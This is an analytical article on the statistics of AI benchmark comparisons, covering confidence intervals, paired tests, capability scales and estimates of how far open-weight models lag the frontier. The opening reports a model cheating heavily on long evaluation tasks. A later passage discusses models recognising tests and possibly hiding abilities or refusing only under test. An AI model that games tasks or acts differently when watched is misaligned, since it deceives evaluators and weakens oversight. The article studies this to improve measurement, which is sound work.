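Evaluators who detect cheating still have to decide how to score it. Suppose a new model attempts 20 long tasks. It solves six honestly, fails four and cheats on ten. Its score is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 60% if the evaluator discards those attempts and 80% if they count as successes. An older model that solves eight of the 20 and never cheats scores 40% under all three rules, so it outscores the new model only if cheating counts as failure.

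METR faced this problem in June 2026 with GPT-5.6 Sol. According to R&D World, it detected cheating more often than in any public model it had evaluated before. The three estimates of Sol's time horizon mentioned earlier also differ greatly in precision:

| Cheating attempts | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| counted as failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
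| discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| counted as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* points out that a score of 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. A score of 270 hours would put it far ahead of both. Both scores come from the same runs, so whether Sol appears to improve on a model released four months earlier depends on which score is used.

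Each rule has a fault. Counting cheating as failure may understate what the model can do, since it might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. Counting it as success credits the model for something other than the skill being tested. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. The best solution is to close the loophole and rerun those tasks for every model in the comparison. If that is impossible, the evaluator should report the score under each rule with the number of cheating attempts, and search the older models' runs for cheating with the same care. Cheating is easier to find with access to a model's private reasoning, which METR had for Sol but evaluators don't have for every reference model.

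A model can also recognise that it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 at telling them apart, compared with 0.92 for a human baseline. The models did better on transcripts of agents at work than on ordinary chats. These models are now more than a year old, and newer ones may well be better at this.

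A model that can recognise a test when asked may not act on that recognition. On a mathematics benchmark, recognition probably matters little, because the model has the same reason to answer correctly whether or not it recognises the test. It matters more for safety tests, where a model could refuse a harmful request only because it suspects a test, or hide a dangerous ability. If a newer model refuses more often than an older one, an evaluator should repeat some of the tests in a form that looks like ordinary work. If the gap then shrinks, part of the newer model's apparent improvement came from recognising the test.

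## Deciding whether a difference is real

GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on GPQA Diamond, or 181 correct answers out of 198, and GPT-5.5 scored 95.5%, or 189. Even if both models worked under the same conditions and neither had seen the questions before, a gap of eight questions could be due to chance.

### Two sources of chance

One source of random error in the score is the choice of questions. GLM-5.2 might have scored higher or lower on another 198 science questions of the same kind. The other source is the model itself, which may answer the same question correctly on one run and wrongly on the next.

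Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, writes the variance of a score as the sum of these two parts, divided by the number of questions n:

Var(score) = (Var(x) + E[σ²]) / n

Here x is the model's chance of answering a question correctly, so Var(x) measures how much that chance differs between questions. E[σ²] is the variance of repeated answers to the same question, averaged over questions. The square root of the whole expression is the standard error, which indicates how far a score typically falls from the one the model would get on an unlimited number of similar questions.

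If a model answers each question once and every answer is right or wrong, the two parts add up to p(1 − p), where p is the score:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

The standard error for GLM-5.2 is √(0.914 × 0.086 / 198) = 0.020, or 2.0 points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 87.5% to 95.3%.

Running the model several times reduces only the inconsistency. In Miller's example, where questions range evenly from impossible to certain, a second attempt at every question cuts the variance by a third, and no number of attempts can cut it by more than two-thirds. Miller also advises against lowering the temperature to make the answers more repeatable. Doing so changes the model's behaviour and can turn inconsistency into differences between questions, which more attempts can't average out.

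How much the choice of questions matters depends on the claim. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (NIST, 2026) distinguishes "benchmark accuracy", a model's performance on the questions in the benchmark, from "generalized accuracy", its performance on all similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Generalized accuracy is usually the one to report, because people comparing models seldom care about a benchmark's particular questions.

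NIST also estimates the two sources of variance separately. The models it tested averaged about 83% both on word problems about simple tables and on a test of logical fallacies. On the table problems, results for the same question varied less between runs, but accuracy varied more from question to question. Extra runs would therefore help more on the fallacy test, and extra questions would help more on the table problems.

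### Three comparisons from the GLM-5.2 assessment

CAISI gives most scores with a ± figure but doesn't define it in the results table. The captions of its capability charts call the error bars standard errors, and the standard error formula gives the same values as the table for GLM-5.2: 2.0 points on GPQA Diamond and 2.9 on the 285 tasks of CTF-Archive Diamond. A reader who mistook the figures for 95% intervals would think the scores about twice as precise as they are.

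For two scores measured independently, the standard error of the difference is √(SE_A² + SE_B²). Applied to three pairs of scores, it gives:

| Comparison | Difference in points | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench: Opus 4.8 (60.7 ± 4.0) minus GLM-5.2 (41.7 ± 4.5) | 19.0 | 6.0 | 7.2 to 30.8 |
| FrontierScience: GLM-5.2 (74.5 ± 3.1) minus DeepSeek V4 Pro (73.5 ± 3.1) | 1.0 | 4.4 | −7.6 to 9.6 |
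| GPQA Diamond: GPT-5.5 (95.5 ± 1.5) minus GLM-5.2 (91.4 ± 2.0) | 4.1 | 2.5 | −0.8 to 9.0 |

A difference is statistically significant at the 5% level if its 95% interval excludes zero. Two equally good models would produce a gap as large as the one on PortBench about once in 600 comparisons, so chance is a poor explanation. The size of the gap is still very uncertain and could be anywhere from 7 to 31 points.

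On FrontierScience, a set of olympiad-style science problems, V4 Pro could be seven points ahead of GLM-5.2 or nine points behind, so the scores don't show which model is better or that the two are equal.

The GPQA Diamond result is harder to judge. The interval for the difference between GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 includes zero, even though their bars would not overlap on a chart with bars of one standard error. GLM-5.2's bar ends at 93.4 and GPT-5.5's starts at 94.0, and many readers would mistake that gap for proof of a difference.

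### Comparing the answers question by question

This calculation treats the two scores as if the models had answered different questions. They answered the same ones, and a hard question tends to be hard for both. A paired analysis takes the difference on each question first, so that shared difficulty cancels out. With r as the correlation between the two models' results, the standard error becomes:

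SE_paired = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

If r is 0.5, the standard error of the difference on GPQA Diamond falls from 2.5 to 1.8 points. The 95% interval for GPT-5.5's lead is then 0.6 to 7.6 points, so the lead becomes statistically significant although neither score has changed.

The 0.5 is an assumption, and nobody can work out the real correlation from the published totals. GLM-5.2 missed 17 questions and GPT-5.5 missed nine, but CAISI doesn't report how many of these were the same. Here are four possibilities:

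| Both missed | Only GLM-5.2 missed | Only GPT-5.5 missed | Correlation | Standard error | Exact p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 8 | 0.02 | 2.5 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 12 | 4 | 0.37 | 2.0 | 0.08 |
| 7 | 10 | 2 | 0.54 | 1.7 | 0.04 |
| 9 | 8 | 0 | 0.71 | 1.4 | 0.008 |

Only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong help show which is better. The p-values come from an exact test, which treats each of these questions as a fair coin toss and calculates how often the result would be at least this lopsided. If the models share five mistakes, the gap is just over twice its standard error, which would usually count as significant, but the exact test gives a p-value of 0.08. The exact test is safer with so few disagreements. By that test, GPT-5.5's lead is significant only if GLM-5.2 also missed at least seven of the nine questions GPT-5.5 missed.

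Miller recommends that evaluators publish the paired difference, its standard error and the correlation for each pair of models. For right-or-wrong questions, the four counts behind a row of this table are enough to calculate all three. CAISI could publish the paired figures for PortBench too, since they would reveal nothing about the private tasks.

An evaluator can also calculate beforehand how large a difference a benchmark is likely to detect. To have an 80% chance of a significant result, the true difference must be about 2.8 standard errors. For GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 on GPQA Diamond, that is 7 points unpaired and 5 points with a correlation of 0.5. For two models that score around 50% on 198 questions, Miller calculates that ten attempts per question instead of one reduce the detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 points. (There is a small slip in this example: under Miller's own assumptions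 the figures should be 12.9 and 6.8.)

### Questions that belong together

The formulas above assume that each question is independent of the others. ExploitBench breaks this assumption. It tests models on 41 software vulnerabilities, and a model can earn up to 16 flags on each, for steps from triggering the vulnerability to taking control of the program. A model that can't trigger a vulnerability will miss most of its other flags too.

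CAISI reports GLM-5.2's score as 21.4 ± 0.9. The simple formula gives 0.9 for about 1,970 independent results, about as many as three runs of 656 flags would give. CAISI doesn't state the number of runs, but it seems to have counted every flag as a separate result.

Survey statisticians correct for such groups by multiplying the standard error by

√(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

where m is the number of results per group and ρ measures how alike results within a group are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With three runs, m is 48. GLM-5.2 is 19.3 points behind GPT-5.5, and the standard error of that gap is 1.4 points if all the flags are independent. It is about 4.7 if ρ is 0.2, and 10 if ρ is 1, in which case even this gap would narrowly miss significance. The real ρ must be below 1, because some flags are harder than others, and pairing the models by vulnerability would probably reduce the error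 again. The gap is therefore very likely real, but CAISI's figures make it look much more precise than it is.

The size of the correction varies widely between benchmarks. Miller found that accounting for groups of related questions tripled the standard error on DROP, where many questions refer to the same passage, but raised it by only about 10% on RACE-H, another reading test. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, drew sets of 100 problems from GSM-Symbolic, which generates many versions of each school mathematics problem from a template. When each problem came from a different template, one model's score typically varied by 2.7 points from set to set. With ten versions of each of ten templates, it varied by 9.2 points, and the ordinary 95% interval contained the true score only 51% of the time. The effect was much weaker on SWE-bench Verified, whose tasks come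 from 12 code repositories. Forty tasks from two repositories gave a score about as precise as 26 tasks chosen at random would.

With many groups, an evaluator can calculate a clustered standard error, which estimates the correlation ρ from the results themselves. With only a few groups, this estimate is unreliable. When Qiu estimated the error by resampling whole repositories, the 95% intervals calculated from two repositories contained the true score only 53% of the time. Using a value of ρ from earlier evaluations worked better, and the public results of ten other systems were enough to predict the extra error for a typical new system to within about 3%.

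Repeated answers to one question also form a group. CAISI's ± 1.4 for GLM-5.2 on PUMaC 2024 is consistent with 220 independent answers, but the benchmark has only 55 problems. If the model gave the same right or wrong answer every time it tried a given problem, the correct figure would be ± 2.8. An evaluator can account for this by averaging the attempts at each problem and then calculating the standard error from the 55 averages.

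### Small benchmarks and perfect scores

CAISI reports GPT-5.5's result on OTIS AIME 2025, a set of 30 problems, as 100.0 ± 0.0. The reported uncertainty is zero because its formula depends on p(1 − p), which is zero when p, the fraction of problems solved, is 1. The zero doesn't mean that GPT-5.5 would solve every problem of this kind.

In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue against using the usual confidence interval formula for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred questions. The formula relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. In simulations where they knew the true accuracy, the formula's 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time for 100 questions, and less often for smaller tests.

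They recommend the Wilson interval instead, which stays between 0 and 100% and always has a width above zero. For a perfect score on n questions, it runs from n / (n + 3.84) to 1, so GPT-5.5's interval for 30 problems is 88.6% to 100%. The margins for the other models suggest that CAISI collected seven answers per problem. The repeated answers would justify more confidence in GPT-5.5's accuracy on these 30 problems, but hardly any more in its accuracy on new problems.

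Bowyer and colleagues also recommend a Bayesian method for comparing two models. It starts by treating every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely and updates this with the results:

1. For each model, draw thousands of plausible accuracies from a Beta(1 + correct, 1 + wrong) distribution.
2. Count how often model A's accuracy is higher than model B's. The share of draws is the probability that A is better.

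This version ignores pairing, but Bowyer and colleagues provide another for paired results. Their main simulations favour the Bayesian method somewhat, because they drew the true accuracies evenly from 0 to 100%, as the method assumes. In further tests with other distributions, it generally did no worse than the usual formula. Miller recommends the usual formula for large numbers of questions, and Bowyer and colleagues also accept it there. The Wilson interval takes one line of code and works for both small and large numbers of questions, so there is little reason not to use it for single scores.

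### When too few mistakes are left

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls an evaluation saturated when it no longer separates high-scoring models. By the coin-toss test, this happens when a reference model makes five mistakes or fewer. No new model can then beat it significantly in a single run, even with a perfect score, because five disagreements that all favour the same model give a p-value of 0.06. Six give 0.03.

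Once a reference model reaches 97.5% on GPQA Diamond, or 83% on a test of 30 problems, even a successor with a perfect score would not be significantly better. GPT-5.5 made nine mistakes on GPQA Diamond, so a successor could still be significantly better. But if the successor corrected five of the nine and made no new mistakes, it would cut the error rate by more than half and the difference would still not be significant.

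On a saturated benchmark, more runs can show that one model is more reliable on the questions that models still sometimes get wrong, but there may be only a handful of these, and some may be faulty. The money is better spent on a harder benchmark. The saturated benchmark is still useful for checking that a new model works properly and for separating weaker models.

### Testing many models and reporting the largest gap

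CAISI's capability table allows 34 comparisons between GLM-5.2 and another model in which both scores have a margin. Even if GLM-5.2 were exactly as good as every other model on every test, we would expect one or two of the 34 to look significant at the 5% level. An evaluator who picks the largest gap and tests it as if it were the only one will find false differences much more often than 5% of the time. That gap will also tend to overstate the true difference, for the same reason that the best of 27 leaderboard ratings is too high.

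The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of comparisons, which keeps the risk of any false finding below 5%. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no greater than 0.05 times its rank divided by the number of comparisons. That result and all ranked before it count as significant.

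If we take CAISI's margins at face value and ignore pairing, 13 of the 34 differences are significant before correcting for multiple comparisons. Ten remain significant after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction. The three that don't are Opus 4.8's lead on CTF-Archive Diamond, GPT-5.5's on SWE-bench Verified and Mythos Preview's on FrontierScience. A Bonferroni correction leaves nine, because the 19-point gap to Opus 4.8 on PortBench narrowly misses the stricter threshold.

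If CAISI had named that PortBench comparison in advance as the one that would decide its conclusion, the comparison would need no correction for multiple testing. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026), a study of how web search and other conditions change models' answers, similarly separates its main tests, which it corrects with Benjamini–Hochberg, from the rest, which it labels exploratory and reports with uncorrected p-values. Readers can treat the exploratory results as ideas to test in the next evaluation.

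### What a significant difference leaves open

Ruling out chance doesn't identify the cause of a difference. Opus 4.8's lead on PortBench could still come from the scaffold or from training on similar tasks, and adding tasks wouldn't rule out either explanation. If a scaffold lowers GLM-5.2's score by five points, it will do so whether the test has 50 tasks or 5,000, and the larger test will only make the biased result look more certain.

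Statistical significance is also a poor guide to how much a difference matters in practice. On 20,000 questions, 90.6% against 90.0% would be significant even without pairing, but a user would get only one more correct answer in about every 170 questions. GPT-5.5's 4.1-point lead on GPQA Diamond may not be significant, but if it is real, it would halve the number of mistakes, which could matter a lot to someone who has to find and correct each one.

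Finally, the difference may not persist in another setup. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 22 agent benchmarks and estimated how reliably each one ranks what it tests, on a scale from 0 to 1. For fixed combinations of model and scaffold, reliability was between 0.94 and 0.99. For the models themselves, across different scaffolds, it ranged from 0.15 to 0.84. As the number of tasks grows, the reliability of a model ranking on one benchmark approaches

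V_model / (V_model + V_interaction / k)

where V_model is the variance between models, V_interaction is the variance that arises because some models suit some scaffolds better, and k is the number of scaffolds. The number of tasks no longer appears, so extra tasks can't remove this uncertainty. Hardy and colleagues estimate that even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise reliability by at most about 0.10.

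The figures for individual benchmarks are rough, because the nine benchmarks in the main dataset had only two or three scaffolds each. The formula is still useful for deciding how to spend an evaluation budget. For example, CAISI would learn more about whether Opus 4.8's lead on PortBench comes from the model itself by running both models in a second and third scaffold than by adding programs to port.

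## Placing models on one scale and measuring lag in months

A significance test can compare two models only if both were run on the same benchmark, and an old and a new model often have none in common. CAISI's chart of overall capabilities for GLM-5.2 covers 35 models and uses 15 benchmarks, only nine of which appear in its results table for that model. The other six are older benchmarks, such as Cybench and Humanity's Last Exam, which add results from earlier models.

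### Linking models through shared tests

Exam boards have a similar problem when pupils sit different papers in different years. If some questions appear in both papers, the results on those questions show how the two groups compare. For AI models, the shared questions are the benchmarks run on both models.

In a hypothetical example, an old model took tests X and Y, and a new model took tests Y and Z. The tasks in Y are all about equally hard. The old model solved 20% of them and the new model solved 80%, so their odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) were 0.25 and 4, a 16-fold difference. If the old model solved half the tasks in X, its odds there were 1. The new model's odds on X should then be 16, so it should solve about 94% of those tasks, although it never took X.

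The prediction assumes that the new model's advantage is the same on both tests. If Y contains mathematics and X contains hacking exercises, the prediction could be far off. The shared test must also be neither too easy nor too hard for either model, because a score of 0% or 100% shows only that the gap is larger than the test can measure. A third model can link two models that have no test in common, but the errors in the two links combine. If each link has a standard error of 20 points, the standard error of the full comparison is √(20² + 20²) ≈ 28 points.

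### CAISI's capability scale

CAISI links its models with item response theory (IRT), which estimates the capability of the models and the difficulty of the tasks together. Each model has a capability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the model solves the task with probability

p = σ(θ − δ)

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). A model whose capability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. Software then searches for the values of θ and δ that best reproduce the whole table of results, which may have gaps. This is the one-parameter version of IRT, in which tasks differ only in difficulty. A two-parameter version also estimates how sharply each task separates weak models from strong ones. CAISI chose the simpler version, which it says predicts results well.

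When two models attempt the same task, the difficulty cancels out, and the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference in capability. CAISI publishes capability in points, and 400 points multiply the odds by ten:

odds ratio = 10^(difference in points / 400)

GPT-5.5 has 1260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro has 800, so GPT-5.5's odds are 10^(460/400), or about 14 times as high. (CAISI's May report rounds the scale to a factor of three per 200 points, which gives the slightly lower figure of twelve.) The effect on success rates depends on the task:

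| GPT-5.5 solves the task | V4 Pro should solve it |
|---|---|
| 99% of the time | 88% |
| 90% | 39% |
| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 0.8% |

The same 460 points therefore mean a gap of 11 percentage points on very easy tasks and 51 on somewhat harder ones.

Small differences on the scale need the same caution as small differences between scores. V4 Pro has 800 ± 28 points and GPT-5.4 mini has 749 ± 46 (95% intervals). If the errors are independent, the difference is 51 ± 54 points, a range that just includes zero. Even if the true difference is 51 points, V4 Pro would solve only 57% of the tasks that GPT-5.4 mini solves half the time.

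In its May evaluation, CAISI weighted five domains equally, and the benchmarks within each domain equally. If the suite contained only the nine benchmarks used to test V4 Pro, ARC-AGI-2 and CTF-Archive Diamond would each count for a fifth of the total, because each is the only benchmark in its domain. PortBench would count for a tenth, and each of the three mathematics benchmarks for a fifteenth.

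The one-parameter version ranks models that took the same tasks in the same order as their weighted average scores, so readers can check CAISI's ranking without special software. V4 Pro's weighted average on the nine benchmarks is 63.1%, compared with 70.7% for Opus 4.6 and 83.1% for GPT-5.5. Their order is the same on CAISI's scale, at 800, 999 and 1260 points.

The property also reveals the main weakness of a single scale. If Opus 4.6 is 199 points more capable than V4 Pro, the formula predicts that it is more likely to solve any given task. But V4 Pro scored higher on four of the nine benchmarks (FrontierScience and all three in mathematics). Its leads were only one to five percentage points, and some may be due to chance. Even so, a company that needs a model for mathematics should look at the mathematics scores and ignore the 199-point gap.

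### Two other scales

Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) also combines many benchmarks, but it works with total scores instead of individual tasks. It assumes that model m's score on benchmark b follows

score = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The formula fixes only relative positions, so Epoch sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The standard index covers models released since 2023 with at least four benchmark scores. Epoch AI is confident that the index tracks one underlying factor but says it is difficult to interpret what that factor is.

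Points on one scale don't convert to points on the other at a fixed rate. GPT-5.5 is 460 points ahead of V4 Pro on CAISI's scale and 9.4 points ahead on the ECI. The two scales can also rank close models differently. V4 Pro is slightly ahead of GPT-5.4 mini on CAISI's scale, but in Epoch AI's table of September 1, 2026, V4 Pro has 149.2 points and GPT-5.4 mini has 149.3.

METR's time horizon uses minutes. METR estimates how long each task takes a skilled person, then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. The formula resembles CAISI's, with human time in place of estimated difficulty:

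p = σ(β (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon and β is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Minutes are easier to understand than index points, but the method assumes that tasks that take people longer are harder for models. This assumption can fail for a task that is long only because it involves a lot of typing. The tasks are mostly about software, and the result depends on how METR treats cheating, as GPT-5.6 Sol's three estimates showed.

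Estimates of lag in months have wide margins of error. An older set of METR results, listed by Epoch, gives Kimi K2 Thinking a time horizon of 54 minutes, with an interval from 25 to 98 minutes. The first US model in that list to reach 54 minutes was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out 8.4 months before Kimi K2 Thinking, so the estimated lag is 8.4 months. The lag would be 12.5 months if Kimi K2 Thinking's horizon were 25 minutes, and 4 months if it were 98 minutes.

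### Scores from different editions

Epoch fits the ECI again as it adds models and benchmarks, and a model's score can change even if nobody has tested it again. These are scores from three editions:

| Model | Data up to December 2025 | Mid-2026, undated | September 1, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 154.0 | 153.4 | 153.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 152.0 | 153.8 | 153.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | – | 152.7 | 152.0 |
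| DeepSeek V4 Pro | – | 149.7 | 149.2 |

The changes between editions are well within the published margins, but they can reverse a close comparison. Gemini 3 Pro leads GPT-5.2 in the first edition and trails it in the other two. GLM-5.2 is about one point behind GPT-5.2 in both editions that include the two models, but someone who compared GLM-5.2's 152.7 from Epoch AI's mid-2026 edition with GPT-5.2's 152.0 from the first edition would conclude that GLM-5.2 had overtaken it.

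Gaps in points can't be compared between editions either. In October 2025, Epoch AI reported a gap of about 7 points between open-weight and leading models, which it described as similar to the gap between o3 and GPT-5. In the September 2026 table, o3 and GPT-5 are 2.9 points apart. So the 8-point gap that Epoch reported in May 2026 doesn't show that the gap between open-weight and leading models grew by one point.

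METR's revisions were larger. Its older results give time horizons of 137 minutes for GPT-5 and 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026 with a revised set of tasks, raises these to 214 and 320 minutes. The revision therefore reduced the ratio of Opus 4.5's horizon to GPT-5's from 2.1 to 1.5.

In March 2026 METR corrected its calculations, which lowered the values of recent models by up to 20%. A 20% reduction would lower Opus 4.5's January figure from 320 minutes to 256. A new model that scored 290 minutes after the correction would then look worse than Opus 4.5 if compared with the January figure, but better if compared with the corrected one. If horizons double every four months, a 20% error corresponds to about 1.3 months of lag. An evaluator should take all scores from one edition, record its date, and recalculate the reference models' scores when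 a new edition appears.

### Counting the months

Once the models are on one scale, there are at least three ways to turn a gap into months:

1. Find the leader's model with the closest score and count the months between the two releases.
2. Find the first date on which any of the leader's models reached the follower's score, and count from there.
3. Draw a trend line through each side's frontier models and measure the horizontal distance between the lines.

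The closest match has to come from the frontier models. On the September ECI, the closed US model closest in score to V4 Pro is Grok 4.3 Beta, which xAI released a week before V4 Pro. Using it as the match would give a lag of one week, which is much too short because Grok 4.3 Beta was itself far behind the frontier.

Epoch's September table is detailed enough to apply all three methods to several Chinese models. The last column measures the distance from the model itself to Epoch's trend line for frontier reasoning models, so it needs no separate trend for China (lags in months):

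| Model and release date in 2026 | ECI | Closest frontier model | First frontier model at that level | Frontier trend line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 24 | 149.2 | 8.5 (GPT-5) | 8.5 (GPT-5) | 9.2 |
| Kimi K2.6, April 20 | 151.0 | 6.4 (GPT-5 Pro) | 5.0 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 7.6 |
| GLM-5.2, June 16 | 152.0 | 6.9 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 6.9 (Gemini 3 Pro) | 8.6 |
| Kimi K3, July 16 | 157.3 | 5.3 (GPT-5.3 Codex) | 4.4 (GPT-5.4 Pro) | 5.1 |

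The choice of method changes Kimi K2.6's lag by more than two and a half months. The choice of model makes an even larger difference. The second method gives a lag of 8.5 months for V4 Pro and 5.0 months for Kimi K2.6, although the two models came out four days apart.

Unlike a trend line, the second method uses only the order of the scores, so stretching part of the scale doesn't change the result. A trend line depends on the assumption that equal steps on the scale represent equal progress, but nobody knows whether the step from 130 to 140 on the ECI represents as much progress as the step from 150 to 160.

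Because the frontier rises in steps, a small error in a model's score can change its lag by months. V4 Pro's 90% interval on the ECI runs from 147.5 to 151.2. The first frontier model to reach the lower end was o3-pro, which gives a lag of 10.4 months, and the first to reach the upper end was Gemini 3 Pro, which gives a lag of 5.2 months. This range ignores the uncertainty in the frontier models' own scores, which would widen it. An estimate such as "8 months" should therefore come with a range of several months.

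### Why the published estimates disagree

CAISI put V4 Pro's lag at about eight months on CAISI's own suite and about two months on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose. Other estimates come from the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) and from *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), by an independent analyst who scraped the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The most recent estimate, dated October 16, 2026, is in the summaries on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page.

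| Source | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May | V4 Pro, five domains | about 8 |
| Epoch AI, May | best open-weight model on each day, ECI | 4 on average |
| yaroslavvb, June | GLM-5.2, Artificial Analysis index | 3.4 |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2, overall (matched with GPT-5.2) | about 6 |
| CAISI, July | GLM-5.2, cyber (matched with Opus 4.6) | about 4 |
| UK AISI, July | GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro, cyber | 4 to 7 |
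| Epoch AI, October | GLM-5.3, cyber | 6 to 7 |

CAISI's July report names the models that match GLM-5.2 but gives no lag in months, so the two GLM-5.2 figures based on it are differences between release dates.

The largest disagreement, between CAISI's eight months and Epoch's four, comes mostly from how each defined the lag. CAISI estimated the lag of one model, V4 Pro, while Epoch used the best open-weight model available on each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026. In the September table, that model was Kimi K2.6 by late April. On Epoch's own index, V4 Pro is about eight and a half months behind, nearly the same as CAISI found with different benchmarks.

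Epoch AI also used a lenient test for whether an open-weight model had caught up with an older frontier model. It drew random samples from its benchmark scores, fitted the index to each sample, and counted the open-weight model as caught up if it beat the frontier model in at least 5% of the samples. When Epoch required the open-weight model to have the higher score outright, the average lag rose from four months to six. Under the lenient test, having fewer benchmark scores would tend to shrink the measured lag, because noisier data make it harder to show that the frontier model is better.

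Averaging over days has the opposite effect, because the lag grows by a month if no new open-weight model comes out for a month. CAISI measured V4 Pro's lag around the time of its release, when a model's lag is shortest.

The tasks matter too, even within one field. UK AISI gave models 70 short cyber tasks, with five attempts at each and 2.5 million tokens per attempt. At all four difficulty levels, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4 Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. With the full suite of 96 tasks and 50 million tokens per task, both models matched the same older models.

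On the simulated attack on a corporate network, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and already behind the cyber frontier when it was released. V4 Pro's lag on this test is therefore at least seven months, which the headline range of four to seven months doesn't fully reflect. UK AISI gives the simulations less weight because it has only a few. A stalled attack also doesn't show whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of what it was doing in a long task.

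UK AISI's earlier *Frontier AI Trends Report* used outside data to estimate that open models were generally four to eight months behind closed ones. In AISI's internal cyber tests, open-weight models released between January and September 2025 had lagged by six to ten months. The fall to between four and seven months is encouraging for users of open models and worrying for defenders, but it is based on two new models. Epoch's October estimate for a newer model, GLM-5.3, is six to seven months. This doesn't continue the fall, but it doesn't show that the gap has widened again either, because it comes from a separate cyber index.

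These lags also measure only how long ago the frontier was at the follower's current level. The time the follower will need to reach today's frontier can be very different. When GLM-5.2 matched the February models in June, two much stronger models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had been around since April. UK AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat that jump. In July, the leading US models averaged 76.2% on ExploitBench, while Kimi K3 scored 32%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

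Public benchmarks may make all the lags look shorter. *How far behind are open models* compares public and private benchmarks and finds that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. The article warns that its data are imperfect, and that some private tests may have used hosts that served the open models badly, which would exaggerate the gap. Epoch says its own estimate may be too low because open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and the leading closed developers don't always release their most capable models. The estimates could instead be too high if standard scaffolds hold open models back.

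### CAISI's change of benchmarks

CAISI's estimates of China's lag, eight months in May and six in July, aren't directly comparable because the benchmarks changed between the two reports. The May scale used 16 benchmarks, including ARC-AGI-2 for abstract reasoning. The July report says it used 15, and those it describes are all in cyber, software, science and mathematics. ARC-AGI-2 isn't among them, and CAISI doesn't explain why.

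ARC-AGI-2 was one of V4 Pro's weakest results relative to US models. Dropping it reduces the gap between V4 Pro's weighted average and Opus 4.6's from 7.7 points to 5.3. The July report also added ExploitBench, on which GLM-5.2 did poorly. The report doesn't say whether the remaining domains still have equal weights. If they do, cyber now counts for a quarter of the result instead of a fifth.

GLM-5.2's score on ARC-AGI-2 would show how much the change helped it, but CAISI hasn't published that score. On the ECI, which doesn't depend on CAISI's choice of benchmarks, GLM-5.2 is 1.6 months closer to the frontier than V4 Pro, so part of the difference between CAISI's two figures is probably real. But that difference is between two models from different companies, and Kimi K2.6 had a shorter lag on the ECI in April than GLM-5.2 had in June.

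### How much three benchmarks decide

Florian Brand, writing with Nathan Lambert in May, objected that three benchmarks explain the large gap between V4 Pro and the US models. They named CTF-Archive Diamond, which CAISI only partly ran on V4 Pro; PortBench, which is private; and ARC-AGI-2, which CAISI scored differently from the public leaderboard.

The weighted averages make it possible to test this objection by leaving the benchmarks out (in per cent, with domains weighted equally):

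| Benchmarks included | V4 Pro | Opus 4.6 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| all nine | 63.1 | 70.7 | 7.7 |
| without CTF-Archive Diamond | 70.8 | 76.9 | 6.1 |
| without PortBench | 66.1 | 72.6 | 6.6 |
| without ARC-AGI-2 | 67.3 | 72.7 | 5.3 |
| without all three | 84.1 | 84.7 | 0.6 |

Brand is right about the arithmetic. Leaving out the three benchmarks removes nearly all of V4 Pro's gap to Opus 4.6 and about three-quarters of its gap to GPT-5.5, which falls from 20 points to 5. But no single one of them produces the result, since most of the gap remains when any one is left out. (The table treats the nine benchmarks as the whole suite. CAISI's own fit also includes older ones, and its report doesn't say how missing results affect the weights.)

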